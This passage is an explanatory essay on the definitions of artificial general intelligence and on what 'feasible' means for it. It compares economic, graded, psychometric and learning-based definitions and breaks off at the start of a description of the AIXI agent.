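# What "AGI" means and whether it is computationally feasible

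## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a disputed term for AI whose abilities are at least as broad as a human's. People usually contrast it with narrow AI, such as a chess program, which is competent at one task or a small family of tasks. Wang and Goertzel, who helped build a field around the term, describe AGI roughly as research that treats intelligence as a general-purpose capability, and they say the field has yet to settle on a precise definition.

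People now make claims about AGI that appear incompatible. OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived or was about to. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is impossible, because building it would require modelling systems that mathematics cannot adequately model. Others argue only that AGI would take more computation than anyone could supply.

Suppose that more limited claim is right. Could AI systems still be generally intelligent, or transform the economy? It sounds like a contradiction, but the answer is yes. The question runs together three claims that need separate evidence:

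- A given system is general, in some stated sense.
- A given target that someone calls AGI can be reached.
- AI changes the economy, or creates danger.

Economic effect, generality and feasibility are separate properties, as the example of a freight company shows. A route planner that only plans routes could cut the company's fuel bill by a fifth and replace its planning department, which is a large economic effect without any generality. A chatbot that attempts any written task, at about the standard of a twelve-year-old, is general in the sense of breadth but has no economic effect if nobody buys it. Neither case depends on whether anyone could build a machine that matches the staff at everything. If a consultant had a sound design for such a machine, but it would cost ten times the staff's wages, the machine would be feasible even though none existed and the company carried on as before.

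If a system meets some definition of AGI today, then AGI in that sense is feasible. So "AGI has arrived" and "AGI is impossible" contradict each other when both speakers have the same definition in mind, but often they have different ones.

AGI is sometimes taken to mean a system that can solve any problem. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that this definition runs into trouble whether or not the class of problems is restricted. An unrestricted class includes questions that no algorithm can answer correctly in every case, so no system could meet the definition. If the class is narrowed until success becomes possible, the definition's content comes entirely from the choice of problems, and the "universal problem solver" is merely competent within a bounded set of tasks. The first objection is mathematically correct. The second seems too strong, because a bounded set can be very wide,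 such as everything people do for a living, and whether a machine can cover it is a substantial question. Proving that no machine can solve every problem also doesn't rule out a machine as general as a person, since people can't solve every problem either and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence.

### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper on how new technologies might set off an arms race. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can be used in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to be conscious or copy the brain. Gubrud cared that they could replace people in running a mine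 or planning a battle, so this early use already tied the term to economic and military effects.

The phrase spread independently of Gubrud's paper. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book provisionally titled "Real AI". He thought the title too controversial and asked friends for something better. Shane Legg, who had worked for him and later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. He had rejected the existing phrase "strong AI" partly because it implied that other programs, such as IBM's champion chess computer Deep Blue, were weak. The philosopher John Searle had also already given "strong AI" a different meaning, concerning whether a machine that behaves as if it had a mind really has one. The book, Goertzel and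 Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence*, came out at the end of November 2006 with a copyright date of 2007, which is why writers give both years.

The opening chapter, Pennachin and Goertzel's *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, contrasts AGI with the narrow AI that then occupied most of the field, such as programs for chess, medical diagnosis or theorem-proving. They first describe AGI as a program that solves complex problems in many domains and controls itself, with thoughts, worries and feelings of its own. A few pages later, they give a more modest list of abilities, which includes solving problems across domains as a human can, learning from teachers and surroundings, and getting better at new kinds of problem with experience. They also concede that human intelligence is "not all that general". Most people, for example, estimate probabilities badly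 in the abstract but much better when the same problem is presented as a familiar social situation.

How broad a system is and how good it is are separate matters, but current usage tends to blur them. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), contrasts a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models (systems that learn to predict the next word of a text), which were barely articulate but general. Melanie Mitchell, in her foreword to Swan, Nivel and colleagues' *The Road to General Intelligence* (2022), calls Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo great achievements that came nowhere close to general intelligence. Swan and colleagues treat generality as a matter of degree, measured by how easily someone can redeploy a system when the task or the surroundings change. A program that needs a complete rewrite for each new job ranks lowest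 on that measure.

Even "general" has several meanings. Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction last updated in February 2026, distinguishes systems that can solve all problems, all problems that humans can solve, or all computable problems from systems that can *try* to solve any problem they can represent. He says that critics like to attack the "all problems" version, but that no AGI research has ever proposed it. Most current arguments about language models concern the problems that humans can solve, which again makes human performance the standard.

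A definition of AGI can also include economic effect. TRT World quotes OpenAI's definition of AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that met that description would almost certainly change the economy, but systems that fall well short of it might also change many jobs. In the same article, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes the frontier systems of the GPT-4 period as general, but with weaknesses that kept them from fully replacing human labour.

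### Four meanings of "feasible"

"AGI is infeasible" is as slippery as "AGI has arrived", because "feasible" can mean at least four things.

A problem is *computable* if some algorithm produces the right output in finite time, however long it takes. Perfect chess is computable because, with a rule that ends drawn-out games, the number of possible games is finite and an algorithm could in principle work through them all. A phone maker might want a checker that predicts whether any given app will run forever, but no checker can be right about every program. If one existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of the prediction, so the checker would be wrong about that program. This is called the halting problem, and faster hardware does not make it computable.

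*Tractable* means computable with resources that grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the input. If the time needed grows with the square of the input, doubling the input quadruples the time, which is usually manageable. A van driver looking for the shortest round trip through $n$ towns has $(n-1)!/2$ possible trips to choose from, which is 181,440 for ten towns and about $6 \times 10^{16}$ for twenty. A computer that checked a billion trips per second would need nearly two years for twenty towns and about 140 trillion years for thirty. Other methods are much faster than checking every trip, but nobody has found one that runs in polynomial time on every map.

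Complexity theory studies how much time, memory and randomness problems require. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson argues at length that these requirements matter to philosophy as well as engineering, even when a problem is known to be computable. They bear directly on AGI because a method that would take trillions of years to finish would be useless.

A program is *learnable* if an algorithm can find it from a feasible amount of data in a feasible amount of time. Tractability concerns running the program, and a program can be tractable without being learnable. For example, a lock with a twenty-digit code can be checked instantly, but someone trying to learn the code from a record of failed attempts gets almost no information from each failure, which rules out only one of $10^{20}$ possibilities. Spam filters are learnable because a few thousand labelled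 messages contain enough regularity for an algorithm to find the pattern.

*Physically affordable* means achievable with the chips, energy and money that could actually be supplied. A tractable problem may not be physically affordable. For example, weather forecasters can make a forecast finer by halving the grid spacing in all three dimensions and halving the time step to match, which increases the computation about sixteenfold. This growth is polynomial, so the problem is tractable, but a weather service with a fixed budget still runs out of machines after a few halvings.

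These meanings are not ordered so that each includes the one before it. Tractability describes how fast the required computation grows with the size of the problem, so an intractable problem can still be practical to solve at the size somebody needs (ten towns, for example), and a tractable one can require far too much computation. An argument that AGI is infeasible in one sense therefore needs further steps before it supports any conclusion about another.

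### What a hardness result establishes

Many arguments against AGI use the term *NP-hard*, which rests on the difference between finding an answer and checking one. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* illustrates this difference with a jigsaw puzzle. Putting a large one together may take a painstaking search, but anybody can see at a glance whether a finished one is right. Roughly, P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for all of them. The van driver's problem is NP-hard, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory* list variants of it in logistics, microchip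 manufacture and X-ray crystallography.

Mathematicians establish such results by *reduction*, a proof that an efficient solution to one problem would also give an efficient solution to another. For example, suppose that only some pairs of $n$ towns have a direct road between them. Deciding whether a round trip can visit every town exactly once using only those roads is known to be NP-hard. We can turn this into a shortest-tour problem by assigning distance 1 to every pair of towns with a road and distance 2 to every pair without one. The round trip exists if and only if the shortest tour has length exactly $n$. A fast program for finding shortest tours could therefore be used to solve the road problem quickly, so finding shortest tours must be at least as hard.

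To show that a new problem is hard, one has to turn a known hard problem *into the new one*. Turning the new problem into a hard one does not show that it is hard, because easy problems can also be turned into hard ones.

NP-hardness also describes the *worst case*. It concerns algorithms that must succeed quickly on every possible input, including inputs that never come up. A jigsaw with an obvious picture on it is easy even though jigsaws in general may not be, and a delivery firm can be happy with routes two per cent longer than the best. NP-hardness alone therefore doesn't show that no machine could do a job well in practice.

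For learning problems, the corresponding question is about the *distribution*, the probabilities with which the examples occur. A program that learns to read handwritten addresses in a sorting office receives mostly local street names and hardly ever a village in Mongolia, so it can do well there while failing on addresses in general. A proof that no algorithm learns well under *every* distribution therefore does not rule out an algorithm that learns well under the distribution we encounter in practice. The best-known proof that human-level AI cannot be learned from data depends partly on this distinction.

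Nobody has proved that NP-hard problems lack fast algorithms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains that P ≠ NP is a conjecture, often regarded as the most fundamental one in theoretical computer science. Hardness results usually assume it, and results about learners that use random choices often assume a somewhat stronger version. In November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, which concerns computing polynomials with arithmetic operations. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) notes that three separate computer checkers had accepted Anthropic's proof, and that the result would not by itself show that P ≠ NP. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*, Anthropic acknowledged that no human mathematician had yet checked its work. Most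 specialists believe that P ≠ NP, so there is more reason to doubt that a hardness theorem matches the real task than to doubt this assumption.

### Questions to put to a claim about AGI

Wang suggests that every AGI researcher has to answer what AGI is, whether it is possible, how to achieve it and whether anyone should. He also regards announcements that AGI has been achieved as personal opinions, given the lack of an agreed definition. That seems right about the bare announcement, but once a speaker commits to a definition there is something to check. A reader can take the questions in this order:

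1. What does the speaker mean by AGI? The answer should name a range of tasks, a level of performance and the people who serve as the comparison.
2. Is the claim about a system that exists or about a target? For an existing system, ask who tested it, on which tasks, and with how much help from people or other software.
3. If the claim is that AGI is infeasible, does the speaker mean uncomputable, intractable, unlearnable or unaffordable?
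4. If there is a proof, does the problem in the theorem match the target in the definition? Check the direction of the reduction, whether the result covers only the worst case, which distributions it allows and what it assumes without proof. If there is a hardware estimate instead, check the figures for chips, energy and money, and the year they refer to.
5. Would the same argument rule out human beings? If it would, something has gone wrong, at least for arguments that no physical system could behave as people do. An argument about learning from data can survive this check, because human brains also owe a good deal to evolution.
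6. What is supposed to follow for jobs or for safety, and would it still follow if the answers to the earlier questions were different?

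## Choosing a definition based on what a system can do

The simplest way to define AGI is by performance. A system counts as AGI if it meets a fixed standard on a specified range of tasks, regardless of how it works internally. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, defends this approach on practical grounds. Researchers have no agreed method for detecting consciousness in a machine, but they can measure what the machine does. Morris and colleagues also see no need for AGI to resemble the brain, since current language models perform well without learning the way people do.

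Performance definitions still disagree about which tasks count, which people set the standard and how much failure to tolerate. (Definitions that measure how efficiently a system learns something new form a separate family.)

### Economic definitions

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter doesn't explain "most", "valuable" or "autonomous", and the same system can qualify as AGI under one reading of these terms but not under another.

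Imagine an economy with 55 clerks who earn £20,000 each and 45 engineers who earn £60,000 each. A system that outperforms every clerk and no engineer can do most of the jobs, but those jobs account for only 29% of the wages. Counting hours or individual tasks could give different answers again. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* raises the same problem for definitions that require AI to match humans at "most tasks", along with the question of which humans set the standard. The charter doesn't specify which humans either, and this matters because outperforming the average bookkeeper is much easier than outperforming the best one.

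"Valuable" is an awkward criterion because automation changes prices. If translators bill £1 billion a year and software then does the same work for £10 million, the value of translation at current prices falls by 99%. Work that machines have mastered would keep shrinking as a share of the total, leaving mostly work that they can't do. Using prices from a fixed year would avoid this. Morris and colleagues object that some abilities associated with intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, may have no clear economic value. They acknowledge that the market may partly reflect these abilities indirectly, for example through book sales or a chief executive's success.

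The charter also doesn't exclude physical work. Suppose 60% of work by value is desk work and the rest is physical, and a system outperforms people at 80% of the desk work but none of the physical work. That is 48% of all work, so the system fails if physical work counts and passes if it doesn't. Morris and colleagues note that OpenAI closed its robotics research division in 2021, and infer that the company probably didn't mean to include physical work. That is weak evidence, because a company can drop a research programme without changing its definition.

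R&D World reported in 2026 that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described himself as "70 to 80% there" on AGI and expected AI to be able to do almost any intellectual task that a person does on a computer, though still unevenly. That target leaves out plumbing and most of nursing, even though both are economically valuable.

*The OpenAI Mission*, by the OpenAI co-founders Brockman and Sutskever, gives almost the same definition as the charter, but with "automated systems" in place of "highly autonomous systems". A dishwasher is automated, because it completes its work once someone has loaded it and chosen a programme. A highly autonomous system presumably has to decide what to do next over long stretches of work. Software that drafts better contracts than any lawyer but needs a lawyer to brief it each time arguably meets the "automated" wording and not the charter's.

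Some people measure AGI by money instead. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) cites press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, used a much lower threshold when he said, according to R&D World, that AGI had already arrived. He meant an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He also put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero, which suggests that creating such an app would be weak evidence of general ability.

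How much money a system earns also depends on whether anyone deploys it. Morris and colleagues point out that legal, ethical or social obstacles could keep a system out of jobs it is technically able to do. They would count only the ability. The charter's wording allows this, since a system can outperform people in a trial before anyone deploys it.

### Graded definitions

Morris and colleagues examined nine existing definitions, including OpenAI's, and then replaced the single threshold with a grid. One axis is performance and the other is generality, which takes only two values, narrow and general. "General" here means a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill or recognising when to ask for help. They filled in the grid with examples from 2023:

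| Level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Mechanical Turk, a service that passes tasks to people |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
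| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

A system's rating is the level it reaches on *most* tasks. In 2023 the best language models wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but did most other things at the Emerging level, so Morris and colleagues rated them Emerging AGI. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, reports that the paper's 2025 update kept this rating. Newer models released since then, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, need their own ratings.

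The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so the comparison group for English writing is people who are literate and fluent in English. Todd thinks this is the right comparison because employers hire specialists for most jobs, not people picked at random. But this comparison makes Competent AGI harder to reach than it sounds. Very few people could match the median professional in any two of radiology, tax law and Portuguese translation. A system at that level on most cognitive tasks would be broader than any individual person, so a system that falls short of Competent AGI might still be as general as a person.

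The grid helps show when people are using "AGI" to mean different things. Morris and colleagues place a 2023 claim by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, that language models were already AGI, at the Emerging level. They think OpenAI's threshold of replacing labour fits Virtuoso AGI better. On that reading, someone who says that AGI arrived in 2023 and someone who says that no system has met the threshold in OpenAI's charter could both be right, because their standards are three levels apart.

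Morris and colleagues don't supply a test, however. They leave open which tasks to include, whether any are compulsory, whether the human comparison group may use tools, and what share of the tasks a system has to pass. They expect that share to be very high but below 100%, because individual people's abilities are uneven too. They also write that you can show a system is not AGI at a given level just by finding tasks that people can typically do and it can't. This is hard to reconcile with a pass mark below 100%, since if the mark were 90%, a system could fail many tasks and still qualify. The pass mark seems like the better rule, because almost anyone would fail a test that allowed no gaps.

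Percentiles also require data on people, which testers often don't have. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the levels with a taxonomy of mental abilities, finds that existing tests lack robust comparisons with human performance and don't cover the full breadth of human cognition.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports another criticism, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) make in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*: generality comes in degrees, so it doesn't divide neatly into two columns. They propose five levels of generality, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied those tasks are. This seems clearly better for borderline cases. A system competent in law, medicine and programming but hopeless at everything else would not fit comfortably under either "narrow" or "general".

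Morris and colleagues put autonomy on a separate scale with six levels: no AI, then AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and fully autonomous agent. Greater ability makes higher autonomy possible, but people still choose how much to grant. For example, a hospital might use a system only for second opinions even though it could diagnose patients unaided. That system could still be AGI on the grid, which rates what a system can do. OpenAI's definition, by contrast, requires a high degree of autonomy.

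### A definition from human psychology

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in the range and level of its mental abilities. Unlike Morris and colleagues, they specify the tasks, which they take from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Psychologists developed this theory by giving people many different mental tests and studying which scores rise and fall together. It sorts abilities into a hierarchy, with a few broad ones, such as reasoning, each covering many narrow ones, such as induction. Most major IQ tests that psychologists give one-to-one now follow the theory explicitly or implicitly.

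Hendrycks and colleagues adapt the theory into ten domains, each worth 10% of a total "AGI Score", and a system counts as AGI at 100%. They published scores for two OpenAI models:

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the Big Five personality traits | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4% | 10% |
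| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that satisfies several constraints | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarise a story from yesterday's session | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recall facts without inventing any | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Decide which shape is a rotated copy | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
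| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each domain covers several narrower abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, induction is worth four points, deduction and theory of mind (working out what other people know or believe) are worth two each, and planning and adaptation are worth one each. The adaptation task requires the system to discover an unstated card-sorting rule from feedback on its guesses. GPT-5 lost the adaptation point and two of the four induction points, so it scored 7% out of a possible 10%.

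People grade the system by hand. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples, and graders can use the best tests available at the time. Passing an existing dataset is usually necessary but not sufficient, because a developer may have trained the model on similar questions, so they advise graders to rephrase the questions as well. This makes the definition harder to game than a fixed benchmark, but Hendrycks and colleagues accept that careful graders can arrive at different scores.

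*A Definition of AGI* acknowledges that its weights are also a matter of choice. GPT-5's score rises from 57% to 66% if we double the weight of knowledge, literacy, mathematics and reasoning, and falls to 49% if we double the other six domains instead. A claim that GPT-5 was "more than halfway to AGI" therefore depends partly on whether speed deserves as much weight as reasoning.

A more basic worry is that tests designed for people may not measure the same thing in machines, and Morris and colleagues suggest checking this before using them. People with large vocabularies tend to reason well too, so a vocabulary test also provides indirect evidence of other abilities. A language model can have an enormous vocabulary and still fail at tasks that a child finds easy. Hendrycks and colleagues partly avoid the problem by testing each narrow ability separately. Their results show a *jagged profile*,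 meaning ability far above human level on some tasks and below it on others that look similar or easier.

The two groups disagree more sharply about workarounds. A model that can't store long-term memories may get by if its users paste in a project's whole history each time, and a model that misremembers facts may look them up. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and say that they create an illusion of generality. They also expect pasted-in histories to fail on work that builds up context over days or weeks. Morris and colleagues judge systems by their capabilities and ignore the processes behind them, so on their approach a workaround that produces good enough results should count. Suppose a shopkeeper remembers no customers but keeps an excellent card index. A psychologist would record a memory deficit, while a customer might never notice. The customer's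 view seems right for judging whether a system can do a job as long as its workaround works, but the psychologist's result is more useful for predicting what will happen when the workaround fails.

Hendrycks and colleagues exclude physical abilities such as motor skill and touch from their definition. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts six physical or sensory domains that they dropped from the theory of human abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues also leave out economic value, because a narrow product like the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent. They say that AI able to cause a pandemic or attack critical infrastructure could come before or after AGI.

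The published scores are now old. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still relied on the original table. The 57% figure is the score of one model from 2025, so it would be a mistake to quote it as a measure of how close current systems are to AGI.

### Whether strengths can offset gaps

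Adding up ten equally weighted domains amounts to taking an arithmetic mean. Suppose a system scores 100% in seven domains and 0% in the other three. Its arithmetic mean is

$$\frac{7 \times 100 + 3 \times 0}{10} = 70\%.$$

The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root:

$$\left(100^7 \times 0^3\right)^{1/10} = 0\%.$$

A system that scores 70% in every domain has both an arithmetic and a geometric mean of 70%. The two systems are therefore equally close to AGI by the arithmetic mean, but the system with three gaps has a geometric mean of 0%.

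Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that strengths shouldn't be able to offset gaps so freely. Human abilities depend on one another. Reasoning uses working memory, for instance, and learning uses long-term storage, so a complete failure in one place holds back the rest. Fourati uses a family of means with an adjustable exponent $p$:

$$\mathrm{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

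Here $s_i$ is the score in domain $i$ and $n$ is the number of domains. Setting $p = 1$ gives the arithmetic mean, and letting $p$ approach 0 gives the geometric mean. Lower values punish gaps more severely, until at $p \to -\infty$ the result is simply the score of the weakest domain. Fourati avoids choosing a single value by averaging over the range from $-1$ to $1$:

$$\mathrm{AGI}_{\mathrm{AUC}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} \mathrm{AGI}_p \, dp$$

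On this measure GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%. (Fourati gives GPT-5's arithmetic mean as 58%, though the published domain scores add up to 57%.) The measure penalizes a single gap severely, so a system with perfect scores in nine domains and zero in the tenth gets below 40%, even though its arithmetic mean is 90%.

Zeros also cause a technical problem, because a single zero makes every mean with $p \le 0$ equal zero. Fourati therefore replaces zeros with one-millionth, and the choice of that number strongly affects some results. GPT-5's geometric mean is 0% because it scored zero on memory storage, but Fourati reports 16% after the replacement. If the replacement were one-thousandth, the result would be about 31%. The choice also changes the average over all values of $p$, but by less.

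For the same reason, the geometric mean gives too much weight to small differences near the bottom of the scale. In the seven-and-three example, raising the three zeros to 10% lifts the arithmetic mean from 70% to 73% but the geometric mean from 0% to 50%. Graders probably can't distinguish no ability from a trace of ability reliably enough to justify a jump that large.

Fourati supports the measure by observing that GPT-5's 24% is close to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, where two versions of the model scored roughly 10% and 18%. This is weak evidence, because a percentage of puzzles solved and an average of means are different quantities, and the scores would not have matched if the puzzles had been harder or easier.

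Human cases give better guidance, and they show that some gaps matter much more than others. A person deaf from birth might score close to zero in auditory processing, and a geometric mean would then put their general intelligence near zero, which is absurd. But someone who can't form new memories needs help with almost everything. Hendrycks and colleagues raise a similar objection to their own total score, saying that a system with 90% overall and 0% for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the score. This seems right, because how much a gap matters depends on which ability is missing and what the system is for, and none of these formulas accounts for either.

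The dispute also matters less than it first appears, because every mean in Fourati's family reaches 100% only when every domain does. The choice of mean therefore doesn't change which systems satisfy the Hendrycks definition. It affects how close other systems score to 100%, and whether they would pass if somebody lowered the mark to, say, 90%. Definitions that say "most" already allow a system to fail a minority of tasks.

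### Whether to stop using the term

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think better definitions won't be enough, and that AI researchers should give up AGI as the field's guiding goal. One reason is that a shared word makes people believe they share an aim when they don't. Another is that vague aims produce bad science, because an experiment with no precise hypothesis can't fail. A team can count nearly any result as progress towards AGI, but if its goal is to reduce missed fractures in a hospital, it can find out that its software doesn't work.

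Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also object to who chooses the goal and why. They argue that definitions of intelligence contain judgements about which abilities are worth having, and that researchers often present these judgements as purely technical. Money or luck can make a goal popular without good reasons for it, and they give OpenAI's economic definition as one example. They use "generality debt" for the habit of promising a tool that does everything and postponing the decision about what it is for, which also makes the tool hard to test. They add that the people affected, and experts in the fields that AI is supposed to master, seldom have a say. They would prefer many specific goals, chosen by a wider group of people.

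They consider the reply that researchers could keep the goal and define it better, and they credit Morris and colleagues with bringing hidden disagreements into the open. They can't rule out that such efforts will succeed, but they argue that people want AGI as a goal because it is a single unifying vision, which conflicts with having many goals. They also argue that the word now carries so much hype that no definition can control how people use it. The first argument is weaker, because a field can have one distant aim and many specific projects, as medicine does. OpenAI's charter and Brockman's remarks support the second by showing how far usage can drift even within one company.

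Others object to generality itself. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) question whether humans are truly general and argue that AI should specialise. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says in the R&D World article that perhaps we don't need AGI right now. He names AlphaFold 3 as his favourite AI because it predicts molecular structures superbly and attempts nothing else. These are reasons to build specialised systems, but they don't show that matching human breadth is a meaningless target, since a target can be clear even if the money would be better spent elsewhere.

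The main defence of the term "AGI" is that it can guide research even if its meaning is vague. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Disagreement on AGI suggests it's near* gives the example of a holiday in New York. Travellers who live far away can agree to buy plane tickets without settling what they will do there, and the details start to matter as they get closer. Similarly, researchers could once use "AGI" to describe a move away from programs that did one thing, without knowing exactly what they would eventually build.

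The AI policy researcher Helen Toner agrees that this was once true but thinks it no longer is. In a 2026 essay, she describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. The term was useful while all systems were far outside the cloud. Today's best systems are inside it, meeting some definitions and falling well short of others, so the term no longer identifies a clear target. Jagged profiles make this worse, because systems may meet different definitions years apart. Toner recommends naming the relevant milestone instead, such as AI that fully automates AI research, or AI that could maintain its own energy and chip supply without people.

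Toner's position seems right for forecasts and for claims about existing systems, where a listener needs to know what would make the claim false. It also limits what we can infer from the disagreement over whether AGI has arrived. The disagreement is evidence that some system has met one of the looser definitions, but it is very little evidence of how far systems are from meeting the strictest ones.

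### What would satisfy each definition, and what would rule it out

Aguilera Briones (2026) observes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that people often cite overlapping evidence whether they claim that AGI has arrived or that it is decades away. Claims that AGI is impossible have the same problem, because an argument may rule out AGI under one definition but not others.

Definitions that require more are generally easier to rule out. If a single ability is out of reach, no system can meet a definition that demands every ability, but a system can permanently fail at many tasks and still meet one that demands only most tasks. But people already have all the abilities on the Hendrycks list, so no sound argument can show that those abilities are impossible for every physical system. A sound argument against them would have to be about a particular kind of machine, learning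 from data, or cost. In the table, "out of reach" can mean uncomputable, intractable, unlearnable or unaffordable.

| Definition | What would count as reaching it | What would count as proving it infeasible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Systems outperform people, with little supervision, at more than half of economically valuable work. The claimant states in advance how to count the work and whether physical work is included. | At least half of the work, on the same count, is out of reach for machines. |
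| Competent AGI, from Morris and colleagues | A system matches the median skilled adult on the required share of an agreed set of cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. | More tasks are out of reach than the pass mark allows, or a compulsory task is. |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A system scores 100% in all ten domains, and independent graders agree. | One tested ability is out of reach. |
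| Fourati's measure | A system scores 100%, which again requires all ten domains, or passes a lower mark that someone has justified. | For 100%, one tested ability is out of reach. For a lower mark, permanent gaps keep the score below it. |
| A specific milestone in place of AGI, as Toner suggests | The named event happens, for example AI carries out the whole of AI research without human researchers. | A step that the milestone can't do without is out of reach. |

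## Choosing a definition based on how well a system learns

A system may pass a test of skills because it learns well or because its developers trained it on very similar questions, and definitions based on performance don't distinguish between the two. Other definitions measure how well a system learns, on the view that a generally intelligent system should cope with tasks nobody prepared it for. Two of these definitions rely on quantities that no computer can calculate exactly, but this implies little about the machines people could build.

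### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that would work for people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots alike. IQ won't do, because it compares a person with a population, and the population of machines changes whenever somebody builds a better one. Nor can a tester explain the task to a dog. Legg and Hutter therefore borrow the method of animal experiments, which is to reward good behaviour and let the subject work out what earns the reward. In words, they define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. As a formula, it is

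$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, meaning a rule that picks the next action from everything the agent has observed so far.
- $\mu$ is an environment, such as a maze or a chess opponent. It responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose rewards add up to no more than 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect to earn in environment $\mu$.
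- $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so it is small for simple environments and large for complicated ones.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, pronounced "upsilon", is the agent's universal intelligence.

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 4 and 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/4, 1/16 and 1/1024. An agent that earned 0.8 in each of the first two and nothing in the third would score $0.8/4 + 0.8/16 = 0.25$. A specialist that earned the full reward in the third and nothing elsewhere would score 1/1024, which is 256 times lower. A chess program scores poorly for the same reason, since the rules of chess take many bits to describe and the program can do nothing else. The measure also rewards learning, because the agent isn't told which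 environment it is in.

The weights are the most contentious part. Any test that covers several abilities has to decide how much each one counts, and Hendrycks and colleagues gave each of their ten domains 10%. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, based on Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They point out that some IQ tests already reward this preference. In Raven's matrices, for example, people continue a sequence of shapes, and the simplest pattern gives the right answer. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes tying intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. This is a serious objection, because the weights largely determine a system's score and the environments we care about may not be simple.

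The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure complexity. Switching languages changes each $K$ by at most a fixed number of bits, but a change of just 20 bits multiplies a weight by about a million. Changing the language could therefore reverse the ranking of two agents.

### AIXI, the ideal agent

The measure grew out of Hutter's earlier work on AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score. Before each action, AIXI does the following:

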